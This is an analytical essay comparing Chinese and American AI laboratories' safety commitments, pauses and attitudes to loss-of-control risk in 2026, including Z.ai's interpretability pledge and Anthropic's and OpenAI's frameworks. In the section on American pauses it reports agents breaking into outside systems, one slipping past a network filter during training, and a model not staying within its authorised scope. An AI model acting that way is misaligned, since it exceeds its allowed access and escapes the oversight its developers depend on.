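Z.ai is the main exception. It acted by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, and Tang's letter a month earlier had promised much more. He planned to spend on the order of ten billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts inside a model produce its decisions. The English-language press rounded this up to "billions of dollars". He also wanted to drop safety patches added from outside and write human ethics, social norms and national law into the model's "value function" as basic axioms, so that the AI would work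 for human welfare and be loyal to the country's laws.

OhmyNews argues that users could remove a filter but not an axiom, because the axiom is deeper. This is optimistic, since nobody has shown how to write an axiom into a large language model, and outsiders have undone other kinds of safety training in open-weight models with a little extra training. The plan also fits poorly with Z.ai's practice of giving models away, because a hospital in Brazil that downloaded GLM would presumably want it to be loyal to Brazilian law.

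### The China AI Safety and Development Association

No outside body makes Chinese laboratories keep these promises, at least on loss of control. The China AI Safety and Development Association, China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, was not set up to enforce them. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". This name puts development before safety, and "research network" describes the organisation better than "association" does.

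It debuted abroad, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Its telephone number and address are both at Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues describe its members as universities, state-backed research centres and research groups under the industry ministry, with no AI company among them. The most surprising member is a ministry centre that mostly supports industry associations and also does testing for the military industry. They suspect it is there to provide office support, or to argue for development against those focused on safety.

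By July 2026 a wider network had formed around the association. Triolo writes in the conference collection that Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tools for testing models, while groups in Beijing work out which risks to test for. But he found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand to see a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek before its release, or that its findings influence whether regulators approve one. The laboratory also trains its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

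### American rules and pauses

The two leading American companies have published much more specific rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, defined levels of danger loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories, and the company promised to pause if a model reached a level for which its safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, now has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" in an area such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

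The companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what others do from version 3.0 of its policy. The company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei later applied the same condition to countries in his essay on pacing.

On 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest threshold in its framework. It began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full capabilities. The framework therefore changed what OpenAI released and to whom, but reaching the highest threshold did not prevent the release.

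Both companies also paused some of their work in 2026:

- On 18 August OpenAI said that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.
- On 31 August Anthropic said that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Its own models had got into the systems of three other organisations during tests.
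- In late September OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced this to an agent that had slipped past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

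These were real sacrifices, and none of the five Chinese laboratories has announced anything comparable. But the companies paused after something had gone wrong, they decided for themselves how long to wait, and outsiders have mostly had to rely on the companies' own accounts. Rules and actions also need separate columns, because Anthropic weakened its written promise in February but still paused work in August.

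### Where American companies disagree

Altman backed Amodei's call for companies to coordinate their pace, and Hassabis proposed a body through which the industry would police itself. Zuckerberg suggested on 15 September that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

His position is coherent, because if each company holds back its own dangerous models, nobody needs a cartel to slow down the harmless ones. It fails if one company is less careful than the rest, or if the danger comes from systems that a company uses internally before release, as in OpenAI's summer incidents. In practice, it makes Meta rather like Z.ai, which also delayed a model for safety reasons and hasn't asked anyone else to slow down.

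The companies that called for restraint did not appear to release fewer models. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites Nikkei's count of 16 models from ten leading Chinese companies in September, and estimates that the big American laboratories launched or updated at least 10 to 12 models and variants in the same month. Counting this way gives a small variant the same weight as a flagship model, so it can't show who was moving faster. Still, the releases gave observers in China little reason to think the American laboratories had stopped.

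### Do Chinese laboratories worry less because they are behind?

If being behind explains the calm, concern should rise as a laboratory approaches the frontier, and American companies that trail should be calm too.

Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories gave this explanation themselves to the Wall Street Journal, in Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*. They said that they trail American laboratories by months or more, and that the technology is so immature that an existential threat looks distant. Qian said in the same report that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things. She added that Chinese researchers don't have the same culture of evaluating effects on society. That is a separate explanation, and catching up with American laboratories wouldn't change it.

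Z.ai fits the prediction well. In January Tang thought the gap with America might still be widening, because the best American models are closed and Chinese successes with open ones made China's position look better than it was. In August the company claimed to have matched Anthropic's Mythos at finding security flaws, and it released GLM-5.3 in stages. By November Tang was talking about human oversight.

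Moonshot is an exception to the pattern that companies closer to the frontier worry more about risk. In July its Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It had fallen to ninth by mid-September. For a few weeks Moonshot was about as close to the frontier as any Chinese company has been, yet it published the model's weights without any notable warning. The American evidence is also mixed. Meta fits the pattern, since it has spent much of the past two years behind OpenAI and Anthropic and is calmer than either. Elon Musk's company doesn't, since it has also trailed them but Musk backed Amodei.

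The capabilities of Chinese models also can't explain Chinese researchers' calm about AI risk, because when Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement in 2023, their models were far weaker than the ones DeepSeek and Moonshot have now. The calm could still come from being behind. A laboratory that follows by six months knows that someone has already built a system like its next one and that the world survived. That is comforting, and even reasonable evidence that any single step is safe, but it stops helping at the step where the leader gets into trouble.

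### Do they lack the computing power for safety?

A shortage of chips probably affects what laboratories do more than what they believe. Laboratories with few chips are likely to test less, and to start testing more once they get more chips or money.

Lin Junyang, who then led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told the January summit that American computing power may be 10 to 100 times China's. He said that serving customers already used up most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI and others put a huge amount into research on the next generation. If a thorough set of safety tests took 1 per cent of a large American laboratory's computing power, the same tests would take 10 per cent at a laboratory with a tenth as much. Moonshot was so short of chips after Kimi K3 came out that it temporarily refused new subscribers.

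Several people at the July conference told Graylin that laboratories with few resources are more likely to cut corners, and that America would allow China more chips if it really cared about safety. This argument suits companies that want chips, but it may still be true.

A shortage of chips is probably not the main obstacle to safety work. Alibaba and Tencent are far richer than the smaller companies, yet Z.ai has done the most in public, and it told Grace that it competes with fewer chips and less capital than its rivals. Many useful tests also need little computing power. Checking whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent, for example, takes only a few thousand questions. Warning about AI risk takes no chips, so the shortage can't explain why so few company leaders do it.

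Z.ai set aside nearly three billion dollars from its September fundraising for new models and self-training. If the ten billion yuan for interpretability is additional, it would increase that sum by almost half, which would be an extraordinary share for safety research at any company. So far, the interpretability funding appears only in a letter.

### Are they afraid to speak?

If company leaders are worried but afraid to say so, they would likely say little about subjects on which the Party has taken a position, and express more alarm in private than in public.

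Executives at Chinese laboratories have reasons to be careful about what they say. In November 2020 the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, days after its founder Jack Ma publicly criticised regulators. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) places this at the start of a two-year crackdown in which Alibaba also paid a fine of $2.8 billion. State newspapers have called Amodei's essay a Cold War plot, and an executive who remembers the crackdown will not volunteer an opinion on it.

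The limits are looser than this suggests, however. When the internet regulator proposed rules for generative AI in 2023 that would have required all training data and answers to be true, scholars published detailed objections and companies lobbied quietly. The final rules adopted many of their suggestions. Loss of control is also now an approved subject. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* notes that the government's framework of September 2026 refers to a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement". Few company heads repeat the official wording, although they could do so safely.

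Private conversations also provide little evidence of suppressed fear in the companies. The engineers who spoke anonymously to the Wall Street Journal were calmer than Tang, who speaks under his own name, and so were the people Graylin met. Talking to a foreigner in Shanghai isn't entirely private, but if there were a lot of suppressed fear, some of it should have come out. Limits on speech probably explain the silence about a slowdown, but they don't explain the lack of alarm.

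### Does the business depend on open weights?

A company whose business depends on giving its models away is likely to oppose restrictions on release and argue that openness is safe. American companies with the same business model would probably make similar arguments, and Chinese companies that close their models would probably start to sound more like Anthropic.

NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that a DeepSeek engineer who worked on the company's V4.1 models rejected the slowdown because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable. He spoke for himself, and DeepSeek has taken no public position. His distrust has some basis, since Anthropic bars Chinese developers from its products. Tang wrote in his July letter that real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers, according to Business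 Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*. That is partly right for ordinary software, where more reviewers find more bugs. It is much less convincing for a model that can find bugs in everyone else's software, because attackers get the model at the same time as defenders.

Meta fits this explanation well. It built its reputation among developers on open weights, released another open model in August, and is the American company most sceptical of a slowdown.

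The financial case for open models is less clear. Grace explains that customers pay Z.ai and Moonshot to run the models reliably, so these companies can earn money from models that anyone may download. Alibaba gains when an open Qwen model brings customers to its cloud business. DeepSeek has no conventional business model. It is now partly state-owned, and Graylin and colleagues say its valuation rests on expected state support. If DeepSeek keeps releasing open models, conviction and national prestige probably explain it better than revenue does.

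Alibaba has closed some of its models, which people at other laboratories described as a business decision, and it hasn't become more vocal about danger. More closures are likely, and they would further test whether releasing open weights affects how a laboratory views risk. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* observes that Chinese developers have begun to close models to make money, and Reuters reported in July that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced ones. Laboratory leaders, however, told Graylin they felt no pressure to close anything. If Z.ai closed a future model and Tang then sounded more like Amodei, that would be good evidence that open weights had been shaping Tang's view of the risk.

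The Chinese laboratories' use of open weights explains their positions on release, and probably some of their hostility to a slowdown. The best of the four explanations for their lack of fear is that they feel safe because they are following other laboratories, although this does not fit Moonshot.

### AGI without superintelligence?

A popular summary of these differences is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. The claim about AGI is now fairly safe. In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* contrasted Beijing's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. After Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 came out, The Wire China ran another article that treated the view that Chinese labs are "not AGI-pilled" as a misconception. The two articles conflict less than they seem to, since a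 government can care mostly about economic growth while a company under it works on AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* still finds that Chinese developers discuss AGI less, but it names two significant exceptions, the founder of DeepSeek and the head of Alibaba.

Sources differ on the summary's claim about superintelligence. Graylin found that laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several, which supports the summary. Wu's ultimate goal directly contradicts it. Yao says that when he was promoting his work in Silicon Valley in 2022 and 2023, his first slide was about what matters most for artificial superintelligence.

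Tang uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" almost the other way round. In January he said that computers' strengths in storage, programming and search might add up to "so-called 'superintelligence'", which would perhaps exceed people in certain areas. Existing chess programs already meet that description. In July he defined AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, able to produce original knowledge on the level of the theory of relativity. Most people would call that superintelligence, so anyone who counted how often Tang used each term would get his beliefs backwards.

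His letter also contains an argument that makes the distinction less important. Citing a Google DeepMind paper called "From AGI to ASI", he supposes that no single model ever surpasses a human, but that the number of copies a company can run grows tenfold each year. After five years there would be 100 million copies, which implies a start of about 1,000. The copies would also share what they learned, which Hinton sees as an advantage of digital minds in general. Tang regards such a group as equivalent to a superintelligence.

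He may be too generous, because 100 million competent engineers wouldn't automatically have Einstein's ideas, and Chinese companies may not get the chips to run that many. But a company that expects human-level AI and cheap copies of it already accepts most of the premises for believing in superintelligence.

The summary is wrong about at least Alibaba and Z.ai, whose leaders say they are aiming for systems well beyond human level. It is more accurate about how much the laboratories fear such systems. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis have all publicly acknowledged that one could end humanity. Wu presents such a system as a goal, and Tang mentions risks to oversight but plans to make the system obey the law.
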